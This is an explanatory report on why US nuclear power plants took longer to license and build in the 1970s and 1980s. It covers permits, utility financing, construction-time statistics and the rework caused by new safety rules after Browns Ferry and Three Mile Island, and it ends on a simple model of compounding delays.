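# Why US nuclear power plants took longer to build in the 1970s and 1980s, and what that implies for AI-led development

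## How American reactors were licensed and built

US utilities that began nuclear power plants in the mid-1960s planned to build them in four or five years. Many plants begun in the early 1970s took eleven, although the basic type of reactor stayed the same. The case now comes up in arguments about how quickly advanced AI could change the physical world, because people disagree about how much of the delay came from engineering and how much from rules, courts and financing.

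Almost all of these plants used light water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away from the uranium fuel. In a pressurized water reactor, the water stays liquid and passes its heat to a second loop, where steam forms. In a boiling water reactor, the steam forms inside the reactor vessel. In both designs the steam drives a turbine and generator, much as in a coal plant. A nuclear plant differs from a coal plant mainly in the equipment that must shut the reactor down, keep the fuel cool and hold in radioactive material when something fails.

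### The firms and the agencies

The utility decided it needed a plant, chose the site, raised the money and answered to the federal regulator for safety. It bought the reactor and its immediate equipment, together called the nuclear steam supply system, from one of four vendors: Babcock & Wilcox, Combustion Engineering, General Electric or Westinghouse. A design firm known as an architect-engineer, such as Bechtel, Sargent & Lundy or Stone & Webster, usually designed the rest, including the buildings and most of the piping and wiring. The constructor, which ran the site, was sometimes the architect-engineer, sometimes another firm and sometimes the utility itself.

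These firms worked together in many combinations. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), a study for Congress, lists seventeen architect-engineers and constructors. Two utilities could therefore buy the same Westinghouse reactor and end up with quite different plants around it. The reactor also made up a shrinking share of a plant's cost. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 2* (Davis, 2018) quotes a 1970 government report that put the steam supply system at 17 percent of the total, down from 25 percent three years earlier. The price of the vendor's equipment had held roughly steady while everything else became more expensive.

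The federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power and licensed it until the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975. Separately, state utility commissions set the price of electricity, and so decided when customers would begin to pay for a plant. Many states also reviewed the site and the need for the power. *Reducing Nuclear Powerplant Leadtimes* (Keller 1977), a report by Congress's audit agency, counted 23 states that had passed laws since 1970 requiring some form of state review before construction.

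### Two licenses

A reactor needed a construction permit before it could be built and an operating license before it could run. *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich 1979), a paper for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), describes the sequence as it stood in the late 1970s.

The utility first spent about two years planning. It picked a site, hired an architect-engineer, took bids for the reactor and collected a year of environmental data. It then sent the NRC an application with a preliminary safety analysis report, an environmental report and information for an antitrust review. If the NRC staff found the application complete enough to work on, they docketed it and the formal review began.

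Safety and environmental reviews ran at the same time. For the safety review, the staff compared the design with the NRC's requirements and sent the utility two rounds of questions, generally several hundred in all. Answering them often led to design changes. After the staff wrote up its findings, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent board of up to 15 experts, did its own review and sent the commission a letter with its opinion. For the environmental review, the staff wrote an impact statement, which had to compare the proposed plant with alternatives that used other sites or other fuels. The staff also considered whether the region needed the power and whether the utility could afford to finish the plant.

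A three-member Atomic Safety and Licensing Board then held a public hearing, which was required even if nobody objected. Members of the public could make a statement or ask to become intervenors, full parties with the right to cross-examine witnesses. The board then granted or refused the permit, and the losing side could appeal within the NRC and then to the courts. For applications that regulators accepted between 1971 and 1975, Keller found that reviews averaged 24 months when nobody contested the permit at the hearing and 29 months when somebody did. The five-month difference is at best a rough estimate of the delay opposition caused, since the contested plants may also have had harder sites.

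From April 1974, a utility could start some work before it received a construction permit. Once the board had settled the environmental and site questions, the NRC could issue a limited work authorization, which covered site preparation and in some cases foundations. The NRC hoped to issue these within 10 months of an application, but the first 21 took 18 months on average. As a result, a plant's construction permit can be dated well after crews began to dig.

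About a third of the way through construction, crews set the reactor pressure vessel, the heavy steel container that holds the fuel, on its mounts. They then built the controls, piping connections and containment around it. Two or more years before the expected finish, the utility applied for its operating license with a final safety analysis report that described the plant as built. The staff and the advisory committee reviewed the application again, but this time a hearing took place only if an interested party asked for one. Once it had the license, the utility loaded fuel, started the first chain reaction and tested the plant for about six months before selling power commercially.

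Ehrlich also drew the whole sequence as a critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the finishing date. He took the durations from a January 1978 report by the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association. In his diagram, a typical project takes about eleven years from site selection to commercial operation, including six years of construction. By Keller's averages, planning took two years and the permit review took two to two and a half, which accounts for most of the rest. Lead times had reached this length before the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in March 1979.

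In its reply to Keller's report, the NRC argued that licensing lay on the critical path for no more than about three years in ten. The durations support this, though the agency had an obvious interest in saying so. The operating-license review ran in parallel with construction and delayed a plant only if the plant was ready before the review was finished. The three-year figure omits regulation's effect on construction itself. If a new rule forced a redesign in the fourth year of construction, the lost months would appear as construction time on a diagram like Ehrlich's.

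### A design finished during construction

Plants could be extensively redesigned because much of the design was unfinished when work began. According to Ehrlich, only 30 to 35 percent of the design was finished at the time of the permit review. The Office of Technology Assessment put the figure at 10 to 20 percent for some applications. The preliminary safety report described the plant and its safety features in general terms. Engineers worked out the rest during construction, and the NRC approved it as they went.

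The overlap let utilities start building much earlier than if they had waited for complete drawings. It worked as long as the requirements stayed the same. When they changed, engineers had to rework drawings they had just finished, and crews sometimes had to alter what they had already installed. In a crowded building, one thicker pipe can require new supports, a different cable route and another hole through a concrete wall.

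The permit only partly protected the utility from this. NRC rules limited backfits, which are changes the regulator requires to a design it has already approved or to a plant already built or under construction. A backfit had to bring "substantial additional protection". But that test covered only approved designs, and perhaps two-thirds of the plant had no detailed design yet, so the NRC could apply its newest thinking to each part as the drawings came in.

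Keller noted that utilities, as well as regulators, changed designs during construction. Utilities did so to make a plant easier to run or maintain, to adopt a better engineering solution, or to save money. Such changes are easier and more tempting when the design is unfinished. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, most parties to the nuclear debate agreed by 1984 that more complete designs at the permit stage would have prevented many of the construction problems. Nobody had measured this effect, but the agreement is some evidence for it, since the parties disagreed about nearly everything else. NRC officials said they would now expect an essentially complete design with any new application.

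Standard designs were the other proposed remedy, and the early results were mixed. The AEC began a standardization program in 1973, but Keller found that reviews of applications using standard designs took, or were expected to take, 18 to 34 months, as long as other reviews. Because the standard designs covered only part of the plant, the staff still had to check that the vendor's portion fitted the architect-engineer's portion and that both suited the site. A group of utilities had better results by sharing one Westinghouse-based plant design, called SNUPPS, across four power stations. Ehrlich reported that the staff time for each of their safety reviews fell from an average of 10 person-years to 2.5, though the calendar time may not have fallen in proportion.

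### Paying for a plant

Private utilities were regulated monopolies. State commissions let them charge customers for running costs plus a return on the rate base, the value of the plant and equipment in service. Many states excluded unfinished reactors from the rate base, in whole or in part, so utilities borrowed or sold stock to fund construction and had to pay investors for years before a reactor earned anything.

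Accountants covered the gap with an entry called the allowance for funds used during construction. Each year the utility calculated the carrying charge on the money tied up in the plant, recorded it as income, though it brought in no cash, and added it to the cost of the plant. When the reactor entered service, the accumulated charge went into the rate base with the other construction costs, and customers paid it off over the life of the plant. The alternative was to put construction work in progress into the rate base immediately, so that customers paid the carrying charge as it arose. Consumer advocates feared that this would remove the pressure to finish on time, and by the early 1980s eight states had banned the practice.

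Long construction is expensive because carrying charges compound. If a utility spends $1 billion evenly over six years at 9 percent a year, the rate Ehrlich used, it accumulates about $310 million in carrying charges. If it spends the same $1 billion on the same plant over eleven years, the charges come to about $670 million.

Ehrlich estimated what a single month of delay would add to the cost of a 1,100-megawatt reactor due in 1987.

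| Cost of one month's delay (millions of dollars) | Before the construction permit | During construction |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement electricity from old oil-fired units | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Inflation on work still to do | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Interest on money already spent | 0.25 | 5.4 |
| Total | 8.9 | 10.6 |

Interest makes up less than 3 percent of the cost of delay before the permit and about half of it afterwards. The construction column gives an average, but the interest cost of delay rises as work proceeds. Ehrlich calculated it by multiplying the capital cost, $1.2 million per megawatt, by the share of the work already done and by the interest rate. By that formula, a month's delay costs about $4 million in interest when the plant is 40 percent complete and about $9 million when it is 90 percent complete. Delay was therefore most expensive when a nearly finished reactor was waiting for a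 license or a repair.

These totals overstate the loss to the economy because, as Ehrlich pointed out, customers would pay the inflated price in inflated dollars. Interest is overstated too, since at his assumed 7 percent inflation, a 9 percent rate is only about 2 percent in real terms. But the utility still had to pay the full 9 percent in cash, which became hard in the 1970s. Investor-owned utilities raised 30 percent of their new capital from outside investors in the early 1960s and more than half by about 1980, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). In 1981, unfinished construction made up a quarter of all utility assets, and nearly half of the industry's reported return on equity was the non-cash allowance. Utilities in that position sometimes slowed a project to save cash that year, even though the delay made the plant more expensive.

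### The order boom and its collapse

Utilities have a duty to meet the power needs of their service areas, as Olson noted in a Washington University law journal. They therefore build to forecasts, and until 1973 regional planners expected peak demand to grow by about 7 percent a year or more, enough to double it in a decade. In the early and middle 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse had also sold complete plants at fixed "turnkey" prices. They lost heavily on these plants, partly because they had underestimated construction costs. By 1967, utilities were ordering more than 30 reactors a year. According to Davis's summary of the AEC's 1970 industry report, much of the early delay occurred because this growth had outrun the supply of components, engineering services and skilled workers. Orders dipped at the end of the decade, then recovered to 38 in 1972 and 41 in 1973.

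The average capacity of newly completed reactors rose from 604 megawatts in 1970 to 901 in 1976, and was expected to reach 1,105 for those due in 1983. Utilities expected larger units to produce cheaper power and, as the Office of Technology Assessment observed, committed to them before anyone had finished one, so builders of later plants could learn little from the first large ones. Later statistical studies tried to estimate how much size added to construction time and cost.

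Electricity demand then grew more slowly than utilities had expected. The 1973 oil embargo raised fuel costs and electricity prices and slowed the economy, and planners cut their forecasts year after year. For 1982 to 1991, they expected peak demand to grow by 1.8 to 4.2 percent a year, depending on the region. Many utilities with half-built reactors no longer needed them as early as planned. Orders for new reactors fell to 28 in 1974 and 4 in 1975, and utilities placed the last two in 1978. By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 of the 251 reactors they had ordered, including 18 already under construction, according to the Energy Information Administration.

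## How long construction took, by year of start

Reactors that American utilities started building in 1966 and 1967 took an average of seven and a half years to build, and those they started in 1974 and 1975 took eleven, an increase of about three and a half years. The permit review also grew by about two years. The more familiar comparison, four or five years against eleven, is between the construction time that owners planned for the first group and the actual time for the second.

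### Three measures

Three sets of figures cover these years, each measured between different points. Ehrlich used Energy Department records of construction permits issued from 1956 to 1977. He gave the time from application to permit, and the total lead time from application to the first loading of fuel. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covers 75 reactors, from the start of site preparation to commercial operation. *Analysis of power-plant-construction lead times* (1983), from the utility-funded Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), measures construction from the permit to commercial operation. The Office of Technology Assessment summarized EPRI's results in *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, a chapter of its 1984 study.

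| Measure | Plants grouped by | Earlier average (months) | Later average (months) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application to permit (Ehrlich) | Year of permit | 10 (1967) | 35 (1972) | 3.5 |
| Application to fuel loading (Ehrlich) | Year of permit | 70 (1967) | 93 (1971) | 1.3 |
| Permit to commercial operation (EPRI) | Year of permit | 60 to 80 (1966–71) | about 120 (1971–74) | 1.5 to 2 |
| Site preparation to commercial operation (Energy Information Administration) | Year construction began | 91 (1966–67) | 132 (1974–75) | 1.45 |

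Construction time doubled only by EPRI's measure, and only if the comparison starts with the earliest permits in EPRI's first group. If it starts with the 1971 permits, construction time rose by about half. The permit review was short at first, but its length more than tripled. It peaked in 1972, fell to 25 months for permits issued in 1976, and rose to 39 months the next year. The 132 months of the mid-1970s are 2.5 times the 52 months that owners planned in 1966–67, but this ratio compares an actual time with a forecast.

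EPRI's figures may also exaggerate the rise, because they leave out work that utilities did before they had a permit. The Energy Information Administration noted that before the mid-1970s this work could be substantial, in some cases 20 percent of all the labor on a project. The two series differ by about 30 months for the earliest plants and about 12 months for those of the early 1970s, which is consistent with utilities doing less work before the permit on later plants. But part of the gap may come from differences in the samples, because the agency excluded turnkey plants, whose reported prices did not reflect what they cost to build.

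### Planned and actual times

Utilities reported their expected completion dates to the government throughout construction, so the Energy Information Administration could compare each utility's first schedule with the actual completion date.

| Construction began | Reactors | Planned at start (months) | Actual (months) | Slippage (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 52 | 91 | 39 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 55 | 107 | 52 |
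| 1970–71 | 12 | 59 | 132 | 73 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | 65 | 131 | 66 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 68 | 132 | 64 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 74 | 112 | 38 |

Actual construction time rose by 41 months between the 1966–67 group and the 1974–75 group. Owners expected about two-fifths of that increase before they broke ground, since planned time rose by 16 months, from 52 to 68. The other 25 months came from longer overruns, which grew from 39 months to 64.

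Plants begun in 1970–71 also took 132 months, but their owners had planned on only 59, so 34 of the 41 extra months were slippage. Over the next four years, planned times grew while actual times stayed level. Owners were apparently learning what to expect, though their plans were still more than five years too short.

Owners' estimates remained too optimistic until very late in construction. When the plants started in 1970–71 were half built, their owners expected construction to take 92 months in total. At 90 percent complete, they expected 110 months, still 22 months too few. Nearly a third of the slippage appeared in the last tenth of the work.

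This affects the bottom two rows of the table, where eight of the 19 reactors were only about 90 percent complete. For those eight, the agency entered the owners' latest estimates as if they were results. In the earlier groups, plants at that stage slipped another 9 to 22 months. If these eight did the same, the averages for 1974–77 are several months too low.

Delays were already long in the 1970s. Ehrlich found 84 reactors with permits and active schedules in the NRC's status report for August 1977. They were 27 percent complete on average, and their fuel-loading dates had slipped by an average of 26 months. Only 16 had reported no delay. The Energy Information Administration later found a similar delay, 25 months, for its 1974–75 group when those plants were a quarter built. Ehrlich also found that permit reviews for 24 projects approved in the mid-1970s had overrun the NRC's 21-month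 target by an average of 10 months.

### How the choice of plants distorts the averages

Many accounts group reactors by the year they were finished, which can make construction times appear to rise when they did not. Suppose utilities start the same number of reactors every year from 1966 to 1974 and then stop. Half of each year's reactors take seven years to build and half take eleven. The reactors finished from 1973 to 1976 are all seven-year plants, because the first eleven-year plants are not finished until 1977. From 1977 to 1981 both kinds are finished, and the average is nine years. From 1982 to 1985 only eleven-year plants are left. A chart by completion year would show average construction time rising by more than half, although the average by start year stayed at nine years.

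Orders in the real industry followed much the same pattern, with a burst and then almost none. Ehrlich stated that construction took about five years for reactors completed in the early 1970s and would take seven and a half for those due soon. Because these figures group reactors by completion date, they are weak evidence of a trend. EPRI avoided this problem by grouping plants by permit date.

Grouping plants by start date can also distort the averages, because the slowest plants may be unfinished and therefore left out. Ehrlich's total lead times include only reactors completed by October 1977. For permits issued in 1969, that was five of seven reactors. Their average was 55 months, well below the 82 months for 1968, but it excludes the two slowest reactors. No reactor with a permit from 1972 or later had been finished, so his total lead times stop just before the years that matter most.

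The Energy Information Administration's data had a milder version of the same problem. The agency left out plants due after 1986, because they were less than 75 percent complete and their owners' cost estimates might not match the final figures. This limited the durations that could appear in its table. A plant begun in January 1974 could take at most 156 months and still be included. For one begun in January 1976 the limit was 132 months, and for one begun at the end of 1977 it was 108. The agency reported virtually no increase in construction time for plants begun after 1970. The cutoff caused some of that levelling off, and probably most of the drop to 112 months in the last group.

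*How long does it take to build a nuclear reactor?* (Ritchie 2023) gives times for some of the plants that finished too late to be counted. Vogtle 1 and 2 in Georgia took 130 months from first concrete to commercial operation. Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee took 43 years, including a long pause after the government decided it did not need the power. A plant like Watts Bar 2 would greatly raise the average for a small group, so there is a case for leaving it out. The agency reran its statistical analysis of construction times with all reactors that had reasonably certain completion dates, and its main results held, but it had to rely on owners' forecasts for the unfinished plants.

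A different error made official figures too high. The NRC's status report put average construction time at 102 months in 1978 and indicated that it was still growing. GAO, Congress's audit agency, objected in a letter to the NRC's chairman, *Nuclear Construction Times for the Second and Subsequent Plants* (1979), that the report overstated the times for second and later reactors at a site. This was probably because these reactors often share a permit and site preparation with the first one but are scheduled to finish a year or more later, so counting from the shared start includes the planned gap as construction time. GAO also concluded from the previous 24 months of progress that the rate of construction was not slowing.

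### Plants that their owners held back

Some reactors were late because their owners chose to delay them. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Perspective on Nuclear Construction*, when demand flattened in the 1970s, utilities often slowed a plant rather than cancel it, because they did not want to write off the money already spent or lose their place in the queue for major components. These delays added months to the average construction time that were unrelated to how fast anyone could build.

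EPRI tried to exclude these months. Its researchers used published sources to identify plants whose owners had deliberately delayed them by more than a year, and analyzed those plants separately. They also studied 26 plants in more detail. Owners had deliberately delayed eight of these by an average of 27 months, and the others by only two or three. The average across all 26 was roughly ten months, well below the increase EPRI was trying to explain.

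In EPRI's figures, construction time rose steadily from 60 to 80 months for plants with permits issued between 1966 and 1971. It then jumped to an average of 120 months, with a range of 100 to 160, for permits issued between 1971 and 1974. Plants in this second group without long deliberate delays took about ten months less than those with them, so the jump remains when the delayed plants are excluded. For permits issued between 1975 and 1977, the average fell to about 100 months, and the quickest plants took 65.

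That last figure is uncertain because most of these plants were still under construction, and EPRI had to take the owners' estimates and correct them for optimism. According to *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future*, there were too few plants to tell whether the fast ones were anomalies. Still, a plausible explanation for the fall is that owners who started later could design for the stricter requirements from the beginning and plan their dealings with the NRC.

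Construction times varied a great deal between plants in every period. In *Nuclear unit construction/fuel-loading duration*, the Pacific Northwest Utilities Conference Committee fitted a normal distribution to past results to express the uncertainty in its forecasts. The distribution had a mean of 107 months and a standard deviation of 21, which implies that about one plant in six would take longer than 128 months.

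### EPRI's conclusion about regulation

EPRI blamed regulation for much of the increase. *Study finds declining construction leadtimes for nukes being built* (1983), in the trade magazine *Electric Light & Power*, reports that EPRI attributed 50 percent of the delay to successive tightening of requirements, which the industry called ratcheting. It attributed 22 percent to deliberate delays and 20 percent to problems with labor and deliveries of materials. Ehrlich, using the reasons recorded at the time, had given regulation a far smaller share. EPRI also found no link between construction time and a utility's finances, the accuracy of its demand forecasts or its state's regulatory climate. That is surprising, since weak finances and falling demand were the main reasons to pause a plant, but it makes more sense if the comparison covers only the time left after EPRI had removed the pauses.

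The institute forecast that plants then under construction would probably take less time to build than their immediate predecessors. But it also forecast that if utilities ordered new reactors in the 1980s, construction times would start growing again unless the regulatory process changed significantly.

*Nuclear Construction Lead Times* (Radlauer, Bauman and Chapel, 1985) presented the project to a wider audience. The first finding listed in its abstract in the Energy Department's database is that average times "are decreasing over time". The second is that only a fundamental change in regulation could control industry-wide increases. The two findings are compatible when read alongside the 1983 report. The decrease is the improvement among the latest plants, and the increase is the longer trend that the researchers expected to return, because they thought regulation would add time faster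 than builders' learning could remove it.

Nobody could test this, because utilities placed no orders in the 1980s. The evidence that regulation drove the earlier jump is also weaker than a figure of 50 percent makes it seem, because dates alone cannot separate regulation from other possible causes. The jump came when courts and regulators were adding reviews and requirements, but it also came after several years in which orders had outrun the supply of engineers and components. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* adds unfinished designs and inexperienced supervisors as possible causes for the same group of plants.

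### Before and after Three Mile Island

Total lead times had already reached ten or eleven years by the time of the accident at Three Mile Island on March 28, 1979, so the accident cannot explain that earlier growth. Ehrlich put the increase over the previous decade at about four years, and in 1977 Keller doubted that the NRC and the industry could keep lead times from growing further. Permit reviews had passed their first peak in 1972.

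The Energy Information Administration's averages show roughly when construction time increased, if we assume that a typical plant in each group started at the midpoint of the group's two years.

A plant that started in January 1969 and took the 1968–69 group's average of 107 months would have opened in December 1977, before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. Average construction time rose by 41 months in all, and 16 of those months had been added by the 1968–69 group. The other 25 came with later groups, which included many plants still unfinished at the time of the accident. These figures match the earlier split between planning and slippage only by coincidence. The 1968–69 average includes a few plants that took much longer, such as Shoreham on Long Island, which was still under construction in 1983, so slightly less than 16 months of the rise may have come before the accident.

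Construction of the 1970–71 plant begins in January 1971, and the plant is due to open in December 1975. It is already 40 months late on the day of the accident and opens 33 months later, in January 1982. The accident could therefore account for at most 33 of the 73 months of delay, and for all 33 only if the plant was otherwise ready to open on the day of the accident.

For plants begun in 1974–75, it is much harder to tell from the dates how much of the delay the accident caused. The typical plant was due in September 1980 and opened in January 1986, so its whole overrun came after the accident. But the 1977 status report shows that owners of plants at this stage had already pushed their schedules back by about two years. The rest of the delay came while the NRC was imposing new requirements in response to the accident. These plants, like most of those with permits from 1971 to 1974, had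 to meet the requirements before they could operate.

According to *Nuclear unit construction/fuel-loading duration*, the average estimate of lead time rose by 20 months between 1977 and 1982, a period that includes the Three Mile Island accident. Some of that increase must be due to the new requirements, but utilities were also deliberately delaying plants in those years.

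## New safety rules and the rework they caused

A reactor begun in 1970 and finished in 1981 was under construction while federal regulators wrote most of their detailed safety guidance. Its engineers started the design under one set of requirements but had to meet another to get an operating license. Documents from those years record the content and date of each change, and usually the reason, but they contain much less about how long each change took to carry out.

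### The growth of written guidance

In November 1970 the AEC began publishing regulatory guides, which described methods its staff would accept for meeting the regulations. The guides were not binding, but following them improved a utility's chances of a quick and favorable review. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate* (Cooper, 2012), drawing on a 1981 book by the energy analyst Charles Komanoff, puts the number of standards and guides at 3 in 1970 and 143 by 1978. The ratio of these numbers means little, because the series was only weeks old at the end of 1970.

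Davis (2018), in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 4*, calls the safety rules of the early 1970s "continuously moving targets". Benson (2022), in *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, counted the guides on plant design and construction year by year. New guides peaked at 36 in 1973. The staff began revising the guides in 1972, and revisions peaked at 30 in 1978. Many of the early guides may have explained existing regulations, as Benson points out, so the 1973 figure probably exaggerates how much the requirements changed that year. The revisions are better evidence of change, since they replaced guidance that engineers might already have designed to.

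Designers had to follow more than the guides. By 1984, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, there were also three volumes of staff technical positions, numerous bulletins and circulars, and more than 5,000 voluntary codes and standards that regulators might invoke. The industry had written many of the standards, often in a hurry, and the NRC then enforced them word for word.

Strict enforcement of existing rules could add work. A fillet weld fills the corner between two pieces of metal, and its width varies along its length, so designers specify an average. An inspector who read the code literally could reject a weld that was slightly too narrow at one point, so welders laid down extra metal everywhere, which took considerable time. Paperwork also raised prices. Until 1975, nuclear projects could use the same structural steel supports as other construction projects. The supports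 they had to use afterwards cost two to three times as much for steel of the same quality, and quality-control procedures accounted for nearly all of the difference.

### Emergency core cooling

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large coolant pipe breaks, emergency pumps must get water to the fuel before it overheats. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the break. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, publicized its doubts about these emergency cooling systems, and in January 1972 the AEC opened a proceeding to set new criteria for them.

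The hearings lasted about eighteen months and produced more than 20,000 pages of testimony. At the end of 1973 the AEC adopted criteria that included a 2,200°F limit on the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel. It applied them to reactors that already had licenses, which, according to Benson, was rare for a major new requirement.

Vendors met the cooling criteria largely with new calculations and with fuel assemblies that had more, thinner rods, so each rod produced less heat. Utilities could load the new fuel without tearing out any pipe. The criteria therefore probably caused less rework on site than the later rules on cables and pipe supports, even though the public fight over the criteria was far larger.

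### The Browns Ferry fire

On March 22, 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks where cables passed through a wall. The foam seal around the cables caught fire. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Operators used other pumps to keep its fuel covered with water.

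Reactors have duplicate safety systems so that one can fail without disaster, but at Browns Ferry the cables for duplicate systems ran close enough together to burn in the same fire. The NRC issued fire-protection guidelines in 1976 and a binding rule in 1980 for reactors that were operating before 1979. Under the rule, a utility could put a three-hour fire barrier between the duplicate cables. If it installed fire detectors and automatic sprinklers, it could instead use a one-hour barrier or separate the cables by 20 feet with nothing combustible in between. NRC staff checked newer plants against similar guidelines before the plants received operating licenses.

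An engineer can move a cable route on a drawing in an afternoon, but once electricians have pulled the cable, the same change requires new trays, holes, seals and cable.

The Office of Technology Assessment attributes the long construction times of plants that received permits from 1971 to 1974 partly to the fire and to the Calvert Cliffs ruling, a court decision on environmental reviews. But it misdates both, placing the ruling in 1974 and the fire in 1976. The court ruled in July 1971, before most of those plants had permits, so the decision mainly lengthened their permit reviews. The fire happened after all of them had permits and many were well into construction, so it better explains time lost on site.

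### Pipe supports and anchor bolts

Pipes that carry cooling water must survive an earthquake, but they also need room to expand as they heat up. Designers meet both needs with snubbers, devices that let a pipe move slowly and lock when it moves suddenly. In the late 1970s, snubbers costing many thousands of dollars replaced simple supports that had cost several hundred. Many supports are welded to a steel base plate, which is bolted to the concrete with expansion anchors that grip the sides of a drilled hole.

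The NRC's *Bulletin 79-02* (March 8, 1979) reported that many of these bolts were faulty. The owner of Millstone 1, an operating reactor in Connecticut, had found broken pipe supports during a 1978 refueling, and then many loose bolts on intact supports. At Shoreham, still under construction on Long Island, the owner found more than half of the bolt installations deficient. Shoreham's designers had also assumed that the base plates were rigid, which was not a safe assumption for nearly half of them. A plate that bends can pry on its bolts and load them more heavily than the designer calculated.

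The next problem was that some computer programs combined separately calculated earthquake loads by simple addition, plus and minus signs included, as the NRC explained in *Seismic Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (April 1979). If shaking in one direction puts a load of +10 tons on a support and shaking in another puts −8 tons on it, simple addition gives 2 tons. But the two loads will not reliably cancel in a real earthquake, so engineers normally take the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 12.8 tons. The NRC had already ordered five reactors to shut down because of the error. According to *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07*, a later review for the agency, 111 of 124 facilities eventually met the criteria for closing the matter, and the other 13 needed follow-up.

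While checking these problems, inspectors found that the pipes in some plants did not match the drawings. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-14* (July 1979) lists eleven reactors with significant differences. Surry 1 in Virginia had supports of the wrong type, supports in the wrong place and pipes that followed a different route. These differences, rather than the software error, caused most of the overstressed piping there. At St. Lucie in Florida, some earthquake supports were missing and others were on the wrong pipe. Pilgrim and both Brunswick reactors shut down so that crews could restore the original design. The NRC asked every holder of an operating license or construction permit to check its piping.

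All three bulletins responded to faults that owners and inspectors had found in existing plants and designs, and the anchor-bolt bulletin came out 20 days before the Three Mile Island accident. The bulletins therefore do not fit the common account, in which the accident set off the new requirements.

### Following one support through the process

If a plant under construction in 1979 already had most of its pipes in place, the July bulletin gave its owner 120 days to inspect them and report. Crews recorded the route of each pipe, the position, type and clearance of every support, and the location and weight of the valves. Engineers compared these records with the drawings they had used for the earthquake analysis.

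They also had to recalculate the load on each anchor bolt. The NRC considered a plate flexible if it stuck out past the welded support by more than twice its own thickness, unless an analysis justified treating it as rigid. Wedge and sleeve anchors had to be able to hold at least four times the design load, and shell anchors five times. Suppose a wedge anchor can hold 12,000 pounds and the original calculation put 2,800 pounds on it. The safety factor is 4.3, so the bolt passes. If including the plate's bending raises the calculated load to 3,600 pounds, the factor falls to 3.3 and the same bolt fails.

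The engineers might then specify a thicker plate, larger bolts or an additional support. A stiffer support changes how the whole pipe moves and can shift load onto neighboring supports, so the engineers have to run the pipe analysis again. Supports that passed the first time may now fail.

When the drawings are ready, a crew cuts out the old support, drills new holes between the reinforcing bars and installs the replacement. If electricians have since run a cable tray through the space, someone has to move the tray first. Komanoff's book, as Cooper quotes it, calls this a "ripple effect" on related systems.

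Inspectors then need evidence that each bolt has the right size, depth and tightness. If the installation records are incomplete, the owner can test one bolt on each plate, but must test the plate's other bolts if that one fails. Finally, engineers update the drawings and the earthquake analysis. If another trade later needs to move the pipe, they start again.

The NRC also changed its instructions during this work. According to its *Seismic Analysis for As-Built Safety-Related Piping Systems* (1979), it revised the July bulletin after 16 days and had supplemented it twice by September 7. In November it issued a second revision of the anchor-bolt bulletin because utilities had not adequately addressed some of what it had asked for. A utility that had finished its calculations over the summer might have had to recheck them.

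Operating plants had some flexibility. In August, a supplement to the NRC's anchor-bolt bulletin, *Pipe Support Base Plate Designs Using Concrete Expansion Anchor Bolts* (1979), set criteria for running a reactor temporarily with supports below the normal safety factors. In its *Response to NRC IE Bulletin No. 79-14* (1979), Toledo Edison put off inspecting the inaccessible pipes at its Davis-Besse reactor until a shutdown planned for the following March. For a plant under construction, the burden depended on how much was already built. If a base plate was not yet installed, the utility only had to document how it would meet the requirements. Utilities with thousands of supports already in place and no license to operate had the most to lose.

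### Three Mile Island and the action plan

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve that had opened to reduce the pressure stuck open, and coolant drained out through it. A control-room light made operators think the valve had closed. Misled by this and other readings, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. The containment building held in most of the radioactive material.

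The NRC moved licensing staff to work on the accident, and licensing paused until February 1980, so the pause could delay a finished plant by at most about eleven months. Most plants under construction were far from ready for a license. According to the Energy Information Administration's averages, the typical reactor begun in 1970–71 opened almost two years after the pause ended. If the accident delayed that reactor, it probably did so through the new requirements and the work they created.

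The NRC collected those requirements in an action plan in 1980. Utilities had to add instruments that showed how close the reactor coolant was to boiling and whether relief valves were actually open. They also had to review the layout of their control rooms, train operators differently and set up emergency centers. New rules on emergency planning required utilities to agree with state and local governments on public warnings and evacuation, which gave local officials a way to hold up an operating license.

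The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 180 requirements of varying importance in the plan, and the NRC gave utilities no guidance on which to do first. One utility spent $26 million on backfits in 1980 alone and expected its Three Mile Island changes to cost $74 million in the long run. By one estimate, the post-accident changes cut the probability of a major accident by as much as a factor of six at some plants. But the hurry also created risks. In 1980, workers at Crystal River in Florida tried to install one of the new coolant monitors while the reactor was running, and set off a series of unplanned events that ended in a safe shutdown.

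### How repeated changes compound

A late project faces more rule changes, which can delay it further. A small model with assumed numbers illustrates the effect.

Suppose a plant would take T0 years to build if nothing changed. Changes arrive at a rate of r per year until the plant is finished, and each adds d years to the schedule. Over a construction time of T years, rT changes arrive and add rdT years. So T = T0 + rdT, which gives:

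T = T0 / (1 − rd)

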